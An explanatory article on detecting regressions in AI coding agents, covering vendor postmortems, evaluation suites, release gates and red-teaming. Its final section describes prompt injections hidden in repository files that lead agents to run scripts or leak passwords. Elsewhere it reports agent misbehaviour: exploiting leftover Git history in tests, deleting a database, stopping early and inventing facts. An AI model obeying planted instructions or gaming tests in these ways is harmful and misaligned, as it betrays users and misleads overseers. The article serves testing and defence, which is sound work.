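The rise in token use is the study's firmest result, but it applies to one harness with one model. A stronger model might handle a long prompt better. The ten-minute limit may also have lowered the scores of later releases, since they took more turns. Much of the work on Qwen Code had nothing to do with fixing Python bugs. One release added almost 5,000 lines to support other languages in the interface and the model's output, which may be valuable to users but can't raise a score on Verified. The paper's individual examples also call for some caution, because it reports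 version 0.5.0's score as 27% in one place and 32.5% in another.

### Three models in three harnesses

Dan and colleagues compared three open-weight models on SWE-Bench Pro V2 in different harnesses at one point in time. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and have no such limit.

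| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

(The spreads come from unrounded scores.) None of the differences for GLM-5.3 is significant, and the only significant one for Kimi K3 is between Pi and OpenCode. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi than in OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent. A lack of separate tools can't be the reason, because Pi has them and mini-SWE-agent doesn't.

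As with Qwen Code, the harness could change how many tokens a model used without changing its score much. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness it ran in, so a harness that saves tokens with one model may not save them with another.

Some of the harness's effects were unrelated to how the agent worked. Pi and OpenCode include their own copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In 13 attempts, an agent used that copy to rebuild part of the project, and the grader, which has a different copy, then crashed. Dan and colleagues counted these attempts as failures.

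GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had little room left to improve. Qwen3-Next, at around 30%, had plenty but showed no clear trend. Neither result rules out a release that does real damage, and Anthropic has described several such changes.

### August and September 2025: three bugs on the servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the decline to three separate, overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the models, and says the models themselves had not changed.

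On August 5, a routing bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a coming version with a longer context window. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to stay on it. One programmer could therefore get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague using the same product noticed nothing. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

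On August 25, a wrong setting on Anthropic's servers with Google-designed TPU chips began to corrupt some output. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

The remaining bug affected how the server chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server draws from the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic's software found these with an approximate method. This method was supposed to make mistakes only about unlikely tokens, but a fault in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips, sometimes made it drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until late August, when Anthropic's engineers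 removed it because they believed they had fixed the problem that had made it necessary. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed all this, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. An agent that writes a syntax error sees the error message and fixes the code, so the task still counts as solved. The faults were also rare at first. If a fault affects 0.8% of tasks and makes the agent fail all of them, the score falls by less than a point, which is too little to detect reliably with 500 tasks. Privacy rules slowed the search further. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2025), engineers had limited access to conversations that users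 had not reported, so they often couldn't examine the failures.

The complaints were inconsistent because each bug had different symptoms, and Anthropic could not easily match them with recent changes to its systems. When reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load change. Anthropic's status entries, *Model output quality* (2025), credit detailed user reports with helping to find the bugs. The company corrected the routing, rolled back the faulty changes and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality checks continuously on the servers customers use.

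Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought Anthropic relied too much on evaluations and too little on unit tests. His criticism was reasonable for the token bug, because the most probable tokens can be determined exactly and a test can compare the two methods directly without asking a model to solve anything. But the compiler fault depended on the surrounding operations and on how many requests the chip handled together, so a small isolated test could have passed while the real system failed.

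### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code grew again in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product around the model. Customers who called the same models through Anthropic's API with their own software were not affected, so an outside benchmark run that way would not have detected the problems.

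On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium because Opus 4.6 had sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared to freeze. Anthropic's evaluations showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium effort, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. It told users about the change in a dialog and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. One user, replying to a post by the Claude Code team, described losing perhaps a day's work before noticing the new setting. Anthropic went back to high effort on April 7 and called the change a mistake. This was a change of behaviour in the sense of the 2023 dispute, because users could restore the old setting with one command.

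Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recent conversations to make the next request cheaper, but the cached copy expires after an hour without activity, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again. To make that cheaper, the March 26 change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but gradually lost track of its reasons, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

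This bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. An internal experiment with message queuing also made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Ordinary benchmarks would not have caught it either, because their tasks are too short. SWE-Bench Pro V2, for example, gives an agent 50 minutes per task, so a session can't be idle for an hour. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. When the company later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

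On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot, and added a length limit to the system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

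The 3% drop is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks were in the one that showed the drop. A search through many evaluations and many prompt lines will turn up some drops by luck, though luck is less likely here because two models showed the same drop. Removing the line was sensible even if the drop was luck, since the only downside was some longer answers.

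Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version as the public, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It also said that changes that might make the agent less capable would reach users gradually. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier response to their complaints. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) suspected that Anthropic had really deleted old reasoning to save money. Another objected that Anthropic publishes benchmark scores and then changes the system prompt without telling anyone. That objection holds whatever the motive, because the published score was measured with a combination of prompt and model that users may no longer have.

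Users also reported that Claude Code hands some of its work to Haiku, a cheaper model, which the postmortem doesn't mention. Only the detailed logs show this, so the model name on the screen doesn't fully identify which models did the work.

### One user's logs as evidence

Before Anthropic explained the decline, some users tried to prove it from their own records. The most detailed attempt, an analysis written by Claude, covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, from January 30 to April 1. InfoQ credits it to Stella Laurenzo, and *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents the same figures.

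Its best evidence concerns how the agent worked. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit until mid-February, but only 2.0 from March 8 to 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and users interrupted it over six times as often per tool call. These events were logged as they happened, so they are better evidence than someone's memory that the agent used to be smarter.

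The logs are much weaker evidence about the cause. The analysis blames a change that spread during the second week of March and hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. The analysis also estimates that the typical length of the reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February, when users could still see it. Cherny pointed to the launch of Opus 4.6 on February 9, after which the model set the length of its own reasoning.

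The timing doesn't fit Anthropic's three causes well either. The ratio of reads to edits had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the default effort changed. The logs end six days after the bug that deleted old reasoning began and two weeks before the length limit. They therefore contain no evidence about the length limit and very little about the bug, although InfoQ finds that the symptoms align closely with all three causes.

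The user's work had changed at the same time. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project. In March, the user ran five to ten or more at once across ten projects, and requests rose from about 1,500 to 119,000. The comparison is therefore between only about 1,200 early edits and some 15,000 later ones, from different kinds of work. An agent that receives a narrow subtask from another agent may have good reasons to read less.

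The analysis also counts 173 occasions after March 8 on which a script caught the agent trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and none before. But the user wrote the script in response to those incidents, so the count before March 8 may be zero only because the script wasn't running yet. Running it over the old logs would have been more convincing.

Together, the records make it likely that the agent behaved differently for this user from mid-February on, but they don't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new workload. Anthropic would have learned more from rerunning a few old tasks in March, with the February version and settings, than it did from the 6,852 sessions.

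A separate exchange more directly supports the idea that too little thinking was the problem. A user sent in five conversations in which Claude had invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service. Cherny found that all the requests had used high effort, so the new default was not the cause. In another comment, he reported that the model had done no reasoning on the turns with invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The user picked these conversations because they went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem was. But Anthropic's postmortem does not list this missing reasoning among the causes, so the three changes it does list may not be the whole explanation.

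### OpenAI's search for a cause

OpenAI had a similar episode with Codex in October 2025 but found a less clear-cut explanation. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the Codex team found several smaller problems, along with shifts in behaviour encouraged by new features, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. One of those features was compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the agent can continue. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report similar complaints from users of Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI.

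The Codex investigation missed at least one regression. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user named johnzfitch traced it to a security measure that ran each time Codex started. The regression reached users on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and was still there on January 8, 2026, when johnzfitch reported it with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it. OpenAI then fixed it in version 0.80.0.

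## How do developers test an agent for regressions?

Qwen Code's own tests did not detect that a release had raised its token use by half. To notice such a change, a developer has to give the agent real tasks, grade the results and compare them with the previous version's. A set of tasks kept for this purpose is called an evaluation suite. It works like a small, private SWE-bench with tasks chosen to suit the developer's product.

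### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic distinguishes capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite contains tasks the agent mostly fails, so the team can see whether its changes help. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means something has probably broken. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs one of each for its editing agent.

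As the agent improves, developers move tasks from the capability suite to the regression suite. A task should pass many times before they move it. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row. If developers move the task after those five passes, it will cause a false alarm in one run out of five.

Agents rarely score 100% even on a good regression suite. An agent that solves each of 100 tasks 99% of the time passes all of them in only 37% of runs, so requiring a perfect score would usually block an agent that hadn't changed. With few extra runs, developers can instead rerun each failed task three times and raise an alarm only if at least two of the reruns fail. An unchanged agent then almost never causes an alarm, while a task whose success rate has fallen to 20% causes one 72% of the time. If the rate has fallen only to 70%, the chance is about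 6%. The rule catches large drops in a task's success rate but usually misses mild ones, which show up only in comparisons across many tasks.

### Building a suite

Anthropic advises developers to take their first 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, using their bug tracker, their support queue and the checks they already do by hand before each release. *AgentLens* describes how Explyt, which makes a coding assistant, interviewed programmers about work they had done that day or the day before. Explyt added scenarios based on anonymised summaries of chats from users who had consented. In each of the resulting 16 scenarios, a language model plays the user twice, once as a relaxed person and once as an irritable one, so a full run takes only 32 sessions.

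A task's wording is clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on any attempt. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, failed this standard because they asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. Each task also needs a reference solution that passes all the graders, to prove the task is solvable. It's also worth checking that an empty patch fails, as Dan and colleagues did for V2.

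If an action is right in some situations and wrong in others, the test suite needs situations of both kinds. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, an agent could pass every test by searching every time. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) suggests testing whether a coding agent asks for clarification when a request is vague. A suite with that test also needs clear requests, where the agent should start work without asking.

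Every trial should begin in a fresh environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the Git history left by earlier trials. Shared machines can also lower scores. If one machine runs out of memory, several trials may fail together and look like separate mistakes by the agent.

The test harness should match the one customers use, including its prompt, tools and default settings, because all three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 arose in the harness. A test for the idle-session bug could simulate an hour passing instead of waiting for it.

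### Choosing and calibrating a grader

| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Cheap and repeatable; check what the code does | Can reject valid solutions and miss untested behaviour |
| Static analysis, which inspects code without running it | Finds type errors, style problems and some security flaws | Can't establish that the feature works |
| Language model with a rubric | Can judge readability, scope and the agent's explanations | Verdicts vary between runs and need checking against people's |
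| People | Best at subjective judgements | Slow and expensive; may disagree, especially on long transcripts |

Anthropic shows how to combine several kinds of checks, using an invented task of fixing a login that accepts an empty password. Tests try an empty password and a missing one, and three analysis programs inspect the code. Another check looks for a blocked login in the security log, and a model grades the code's quality. Anthropic adds that most coding suites need only tests and a rubric.

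The invented task also requires the agent to read certain files and run the tests. But Anthropic warns elsewhere that checking for an exact sequence of steps is too rigid, because agents often find valid solutions that nobody anticipated. Mullen and Gunderman favour checking steps when the step itself matters. For example, one of their proposed tests fails an agent that edits a build file and declares the job done without running the validator. For complex tasks, they too recommend judging the outcome.

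To calibrate a model grader, people first grade a sample of attempts, and the model then grades the same ones. Simple agreement between them can be misleading when most attempts pass. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 attempts out of 100, both fail 5 and disagree on 10, with 5 in each direction. They agree on 90%. But each grader passes 90% of the attempts, so by chance alone they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The statistic kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

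κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. If one grader is a person and the other a model, the model passed five of the ten attempts the person failed. If both graders pass everything, they agree 100% of the time and kappa is undefined.

A random sample may contain too few defects to test the grader well. If 2% of the agent's results are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one lowers the grader's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The team should include extra defective and borderline attempts, then weight the results to match how often each kind of attempt actually occurs.

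Anthropic recommends letting the judge model answer "Unknown" and grading each aspect of the work in a separate request. Explyt's evidence for its own judge is limited to small, informal trials, in which the model agreed with human graders at least as well as they agreed with one another. Explyt left a formal study for later.

### From a change to a release

A release gate is a set of checks that a new version has to pass before it reaches all users. A thorough one works like this:

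1. Any change to the model, system prompt, tools or default settings starts a run of the suites.
2. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks over the same period, and the developer lists the tasks that newly pass and newly fail.
3. The developer compares cost and waiting time, with limits set in advance for both.
4. Someone reads the transcripts of the newly failed tasks and of a sample of the passes.
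5. Staff use the new version, and then a small share of customers do while the rest keep the old one.
6. The developer watches both groups and returns everyone to the old version if the new one does worse.

*AgentDevel* (2026) uses the second step to decide whether each candidate version becomes the next official version or is discarded. The decision depends largely on the tasks the candidate breaks and fixes. But if a team compares each version only with the one before, ten small declines could each go unnoticed and add up to a large one. An occasional comparison with a much older version guards against this.

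Cost limits should cover the most expensive runs as well as the average. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that the team looked at average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and missed cases in which usage was much higher.

Developers often call the limited release a canary. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests sending it about 10% of live traffic, because a version can do well on a fixed suite and still fail on unusual real inputs. The canary has to run long enough for those inputs to occur. For example, a short trial could have missed the bug in Claude Code's idle sessions.

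### A model upgrade that breaks ten tasks

Suppose a team wants to move its coding agent to a new model. (The numbers here are invented.) Both versions attempt the team's 200 tasks once:

| | New model fails | New model passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model fails** | 26 | 24 |
| **Old model passes** | 10 | 140 |

The score rises from 75% to 82%, and the paired test gives a p-value of 0.012 for an improvement. But the new model fails ten tasks that the old one passed. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since two runs of the same Qwen Code release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, an unchanged agent would newly fail about 12 tasks out of 200. The team therefore runs both models ten more times on each of the ten tasks and reads the transcripts.

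| Tasks | Old model's passes | New model's passes | What the transcripts show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 of 40 | 26 of 40 | Both models make occasional mistakes |
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | The new model's code is correct, but the tests expect a file name that the task never gives |
| 3 | 30 of 30 | 5 of 30 | The new model struggles with the harness's editing tool |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | When a database update fails, the new model deletes the database and starts again |

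The team holds the release back. It leaves the first four tasks alone, corrects the wording of the next two, and gives the model a different tool for the three editing failures. Heule and Katz report this problem in practice in *Continually improving our agent harness*. OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches and Anthropic trains its models to replace strings, they write, and a model makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar format.

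The difference on the database task, six passes against ten, could be luck, but the team doesn't need a significance test to reject an agent that deletes databases. The team changes the harness to require the user's approval for any command that would delete a database, and an ordinary unit test can verify that safeguard. If the team had only added a warning to the prompt, ten clean runs would still have been compatible with a deletion rate as high as 26%.

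The team then reruns all 200 tasks, because the repairs could have broken something else. If the editing failures are gone and costs are within the limits, the team releases the new version to a small share of users.

Real upgrades mix gains and losses in the same way. Xu and Wu asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and by more than chance could explain. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, yet 6% of the problems became reliably worse. On a test of following instructions, the average rose by 1.9 points while 8.3% of the prompts became worse. Xu and Wu used single questions and chose benchmarks on which the models answered many questions correctly only some of the time. A regression suite of tasks that the old model nearly always solves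 may show fewer losses.

The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points. When Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format, the drop was only 0.04 points. A developer whose software reads the answers would need to deal with these format differences before upgrading, but someone who reads the answers in a chat window might never notice them.

### What developers say they do

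Much of the advice above comes from companies that sell models or agents, and they describe their own practice more specifically. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes a check that runs before a change is merged into the main code. The team labels any pull request that might affect the agent's behaviour. Automated software then builds that version of the agent, runs a benchmark and posts a link to the results on the pull request. Before adding a new model, the team tests it internally and compares it with those already available. After adding it, the team runs A/B tests, which give different users different versions, and produces weekly reports.

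The team's own suite, VSC-Bench, opens VS Code in a fresh workspace and sends the agent one or more requests. It measures correctness, effort, token use and waiting time. In one set of 40 runs, the effort level "xhigh" used more tokens than "high" but solved slightly fewer tasks. A team needs results like this before it picks a default. GitHub separately describes running offline tests before any change to Copilot's production system.

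Mullen and Gunderman of Google advise against blocking a pull request because of one noisy run. They suggest running evaluations in batches and tracking the pass rate over time. Batching requires fewer runs, but if the score falls after a batch of ten changes, someone has to find out which of them caused it. A reasonable compromise is to run a few very stable tasks on every change and the full suite once a day.

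Cursor relies heavily on live data. It has publicly described a private suite called CursorBench and A/B tests of different harnesses. Heule and Katz describe two measures of quality used in those tests. The first is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's files after a set time. For the second, a language model checks the user's next message for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a pasted error message, which probably means the user is unhappy with the result. A Keep Rate means little by itself, because users delete good code when their plans change and keep bad code they haven't checked. Comparing two randomly chosen groups of users removes much of this problem.

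After one such test, Cursor shelved a more expensive model for summarising conversations because it made almost no difference to quality. The company also tracks how often each tool fails with each model, and alerts go off if unexplained errors pass a fixed limit or ordinary errors rise well above their usual rate.

Anthropic at first relied on feedback from staff and users to develop Claude Code. It later added evaluations of narrow behaviors, such as concision and file edits, and then of more complex ones, such as over-engineering. After the incidents of spring 2026, it promised a "soak period" for changes that might make the agent less capable, so that they run for a while before wider release. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has kept this promise.

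OpenAI's fullest account of its regression testing comes from its search for a fault in Codex in October 2025. Tibo reports that the team already ran evaluations continuously. During the search, it also tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 on, two months of prompt changes and each type of server hardware. Version 0.45 performed as well as before with about 10% fewer tokens. Some older hardware did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. The company also moved all its employees to the setup customers use. The team still did not find the regression that a user later reported in detail.

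A lower score doesn't always stop a release. GPT-5.2-Codex resisted jailbreaks slightly less well than the model before it (0.933 against 0.967), but OpenAI released it because the company didn't expect people to use it for conversation.

*Introducing FrontierCode* describes how Cognition checks the graders for FrontierCode, a benchmark written by open-source maintainers. Cognition attacks the graders to find weaknesses, calibrates them and has a researcher review every task. Cognition reports a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. That is evidence of careful grading, but the benchmark is for comparing models, not for deciding whether an agent is ready for release.

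There is little evidence that such gates stop regressions. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes one promising case, involving a real-time agent that doesn't write code. Reviewers' average impression of the pre-release version fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 by the end of June, while their scores for the production version stayed steady. The regression never reached production, but nobody recorded whether the evaluation was the reason, and one reviewer gave almost all of the pre-release scores.

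### Testing a model that somebody else updates

Companies that build on another firm's model can't inspect the model's updates, and they can return to an old version only while the vendor still offers it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that these companies write their own "production contract", group their tests by risk and refuse any update that scores below a set threshold. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must succeed in more than 95% of its attempts at writing database code, produce correctly formatted data every time and commit no security violations.

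They tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks that required structured data varied a lot between models. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. Testing by category revealed this pattern, which an average would have hidden.

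The trial is too small to show much more than that. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which Chishti and colleagues take as a possible sign of an unannounced update. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain it. The models also ranged from small to large, so many of the differences between them don't represent upgrades a company would make.

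Chishti and colleagues don't say how many runs a threshold needs. For a rule that allows no violations, the number can be worked out with simple probability. After 25 clean attempts, the true violation rate could still be as high as 11%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean attempts. A company that can't run that many should prevent violations in the harness where possible, as in the database example.

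Some companies test agents on their own code. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes a benchmark built from the company's repository and graded by its tests, because public benchmarks couldn't show which setup worked best in that repository.

Users can also check a product for regressions themselves. MarginLab's public tracker runs Claude Code daily on selected SWE-Bench Pro tasks and reports the pass rate, tokens, cost and running time. In early 2026 it ran 50 tasks once each per day. If the agent passes about half of them and luck between runs accounts for half of the variance, the pass rate has to drop by about 14 points from one day to the next to be distinguishable from noise. Weekly averages reduce that to about 5 points. The tracker's developer agreed that the daily figures weren't very useful and that the weekly ones were more sensitive.

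Weekly averages are slow to reveal brief faults, though. In January 2026, a member of the Claude Code team responded to the tracker's results by saying that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on January 26 and removed it on January 28. A two-day fault affects only two or three of the seven runs in a weekly average. A co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. At the tracker's rate of $2 to $3 per task, that would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

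The same co-author pointed out that busy servers can change the score. That is noise for a developer comparing two harnesses, but for paying users, the tracker should also measure whether answers get worse at busy times.

### Stale, overfitted and expensive suites

A suite gets stale when it no longer resembles what users do. Cursor built CursorBench because public scores had stopped matching developers' reactions to new models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. One task is just an error trace and the word "fix". Cursor replaces the suite from time to time. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) lists a best score of 60.4% on version 4.0 in November 2026, so that version still had plenty of hard tasks. Before a team drops an old version of its suite, it should run its current agent on both the old and new versions.

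Teams can also overfit an agent to its test suite. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a language model rewrites its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that nothing else breaks. After enough attempts, the loop may find wording that helps only with those tests. Jarmak warns that an agent's score on a suite can keep rising after its quality, measured independently, has peaked. The usual protection is to hide some tasks from the person or model changing the prompt, and to regularly add new failures from users to the suite.

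Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that cost is probably why Qwen Code's public tests included no coding tasks. At the $2.90 per task reported for Claude Code, one run of V2's 642 tasks costs about $1,860. A project that released 12 versions a week, as Codex did, would spend over $22,000 a week testing each one once, which OpenAI can easily afford but a small open-source project can't.

Running fewer tasks saves money but may miss the ones that broke. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses past results and a partial run to estimate an agent's full score. It measures how accurate the estimates are, but not whether they reveal regressions. A subset can predict the average score well without including any task that broke. Teams also can't reliably guess which tasks to rerun. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that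 an answer would change from right to wrong after an update and found none that worked everywhere. A small subset is fine for a quick check on each change, but switching to a new model calls for running the full suite.

Public benchmarks that are too easy to rank the best agents can still serve as regression suites. Dan and colleagues argue that V2 can do this because at least one frontier system has solved each task, the graders run on clean machines, and agents can't look up the answers. If an agent fails a task that all recent systems solve, its developer has good reason to investigate.

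V2 can't replace a team's own suite, because it contains no long conversations and none of the team's own code. Models may also remember some of its fixes, so an agent could keep passing those tasks after getting worse at unfamiliar ones. A high pass rate can hide mistakes that the agent recovers from. In Dan and colleagues' harness comparison, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. A rise in tokens on tasks that the agent still passes may therefore be an early sign of a regression.

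## How are coding agents red-teamed, and how are the tests repeated when the model changes?

Red-teaming is the search for inputs or situations that make an agent fail or do harm. A regression suite can miss these because it contains work that developers expect an agent to do. For example, it won't show that a sentence hidden in a README file can make the agent send a password to a stranger, unless somebody has already thought of that attack.

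A benchmark estimates an agent's average performance on a fixed set of tasks. A red team looks for the worst case, changing its inputs until an attack works or time runs out, so its results depend on its effort and access. A team with two weeks, 10,000 attempts and a copy of the system prompt will usually find more failures in the same agent than a team with an afternoon and 50 attempts. A claim that nobody managed to break an agent therefore means little unless it comes with the team's time, number of attempts and level of access.

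### What a 1% success rate is worth

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate and k is the number of attempts. With a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. An attacker often needs only one success, and text planted in a popular public repository may reach thousands of agents.

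If n independent attack attempts all fail, the upper 95% bound on the attack success rate is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 failed attempts. An agent that withstands all 300 could still have a rate close to 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 tries would probably succeed.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a team tries 100 different attacks once each and one works. An attacker would have to keep trying if every attack had the same small chance of working, but could succeed at will if that one attack works every time. An agent may also be vulnerable in one repository out of 100 and safe in the rest, in which case repeating the attack in a safe repository achieves nothing. The success rate is 1% in all three cases. A useful report therefore also gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt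 succeeded, and the number of attempts allowed in each.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A coding agent reads its user's request as text, along with source files, issues, web pages and command output. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into one of these other sources, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers hid instructions in pull request titles, issue comments and the rule files where projects keep standing instructions for agents. Yue Liu and colleagues hijacked AI code editors in up to 84% of attempts, but that is the maximum for one configuration and is little guide to how a typical agent would behave. The GitInject project reproduced eleven attacks in live GitHub workflows with four AI providers.

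Testers can grade an injection safely by giving it a harmless goal. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to explain what each of 100 repositories did. The planted text told it to run a script that only printed two unique markers. The attack had succeeded if the markers appeared in the output, so no judge model was necessary. However, an agent that runs a harmless-looking script might still refuse to send away a password, so a test of password theft needs a fake password and a fake destination.

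*Beyond the Payload* (2026) grades both the attack's success and whether the agent warned the user. Success rates varied by up to 4.5 times depending on the task the user had asked for. Running tests was especially risky, because agents treated the injected files as part of the machinery and seldom raised an alarm. Vague requests lowered the success rate, but only because the agents did less work and stopped earlier. It helps to split the rate in two:

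attack success rate = P(agent reads the text) × P(agent obeys, having read it)

If an agent reads the planted text in 60% of runs and obeys it in 10% of those, the attack succeeds in 6% of runs. If an update makes the agent read the text in only 20% of runs but obey it in 20% of those, the attack's success rate falls to 4%, even though the agent is now twice as likely to obey the text when it reads it. Testers should therefore log whether the agent read the text.

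The developers of the leading models report progress against injection attacks. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when attackers could adapt and had 200 attempts per scenario, attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next system card, reports a further improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

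A fivefold drop is a real gain, but how safe it makes the model depends on whether the percentages are per attempt or per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time, down from 98.5% at the older model's rate. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, Fable 5 is far safer than the 56% figure implies.

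### Why adaptive attacks find more

Let s(x) be the probability that attack x succeeds. Testing with a fixed set of attacks measures the average of s(x) over that set. An attacker wants the attack with the highest s(x), whether or not it is in the set.

A developer can lower the average attack success rate by training the model on known attacks or filtering out text that resembles them, but neither step may affect an attack with different wording. An adaptive attacker uses the agent's responses to choose the next attempt, so the developer has to build the defence without seeing these attacks. If the agent ignores a command because it looks out of place, the attacker can try a different pretext or a different file. If the defence is a filter, the attacker can test new wordings until one gets through.

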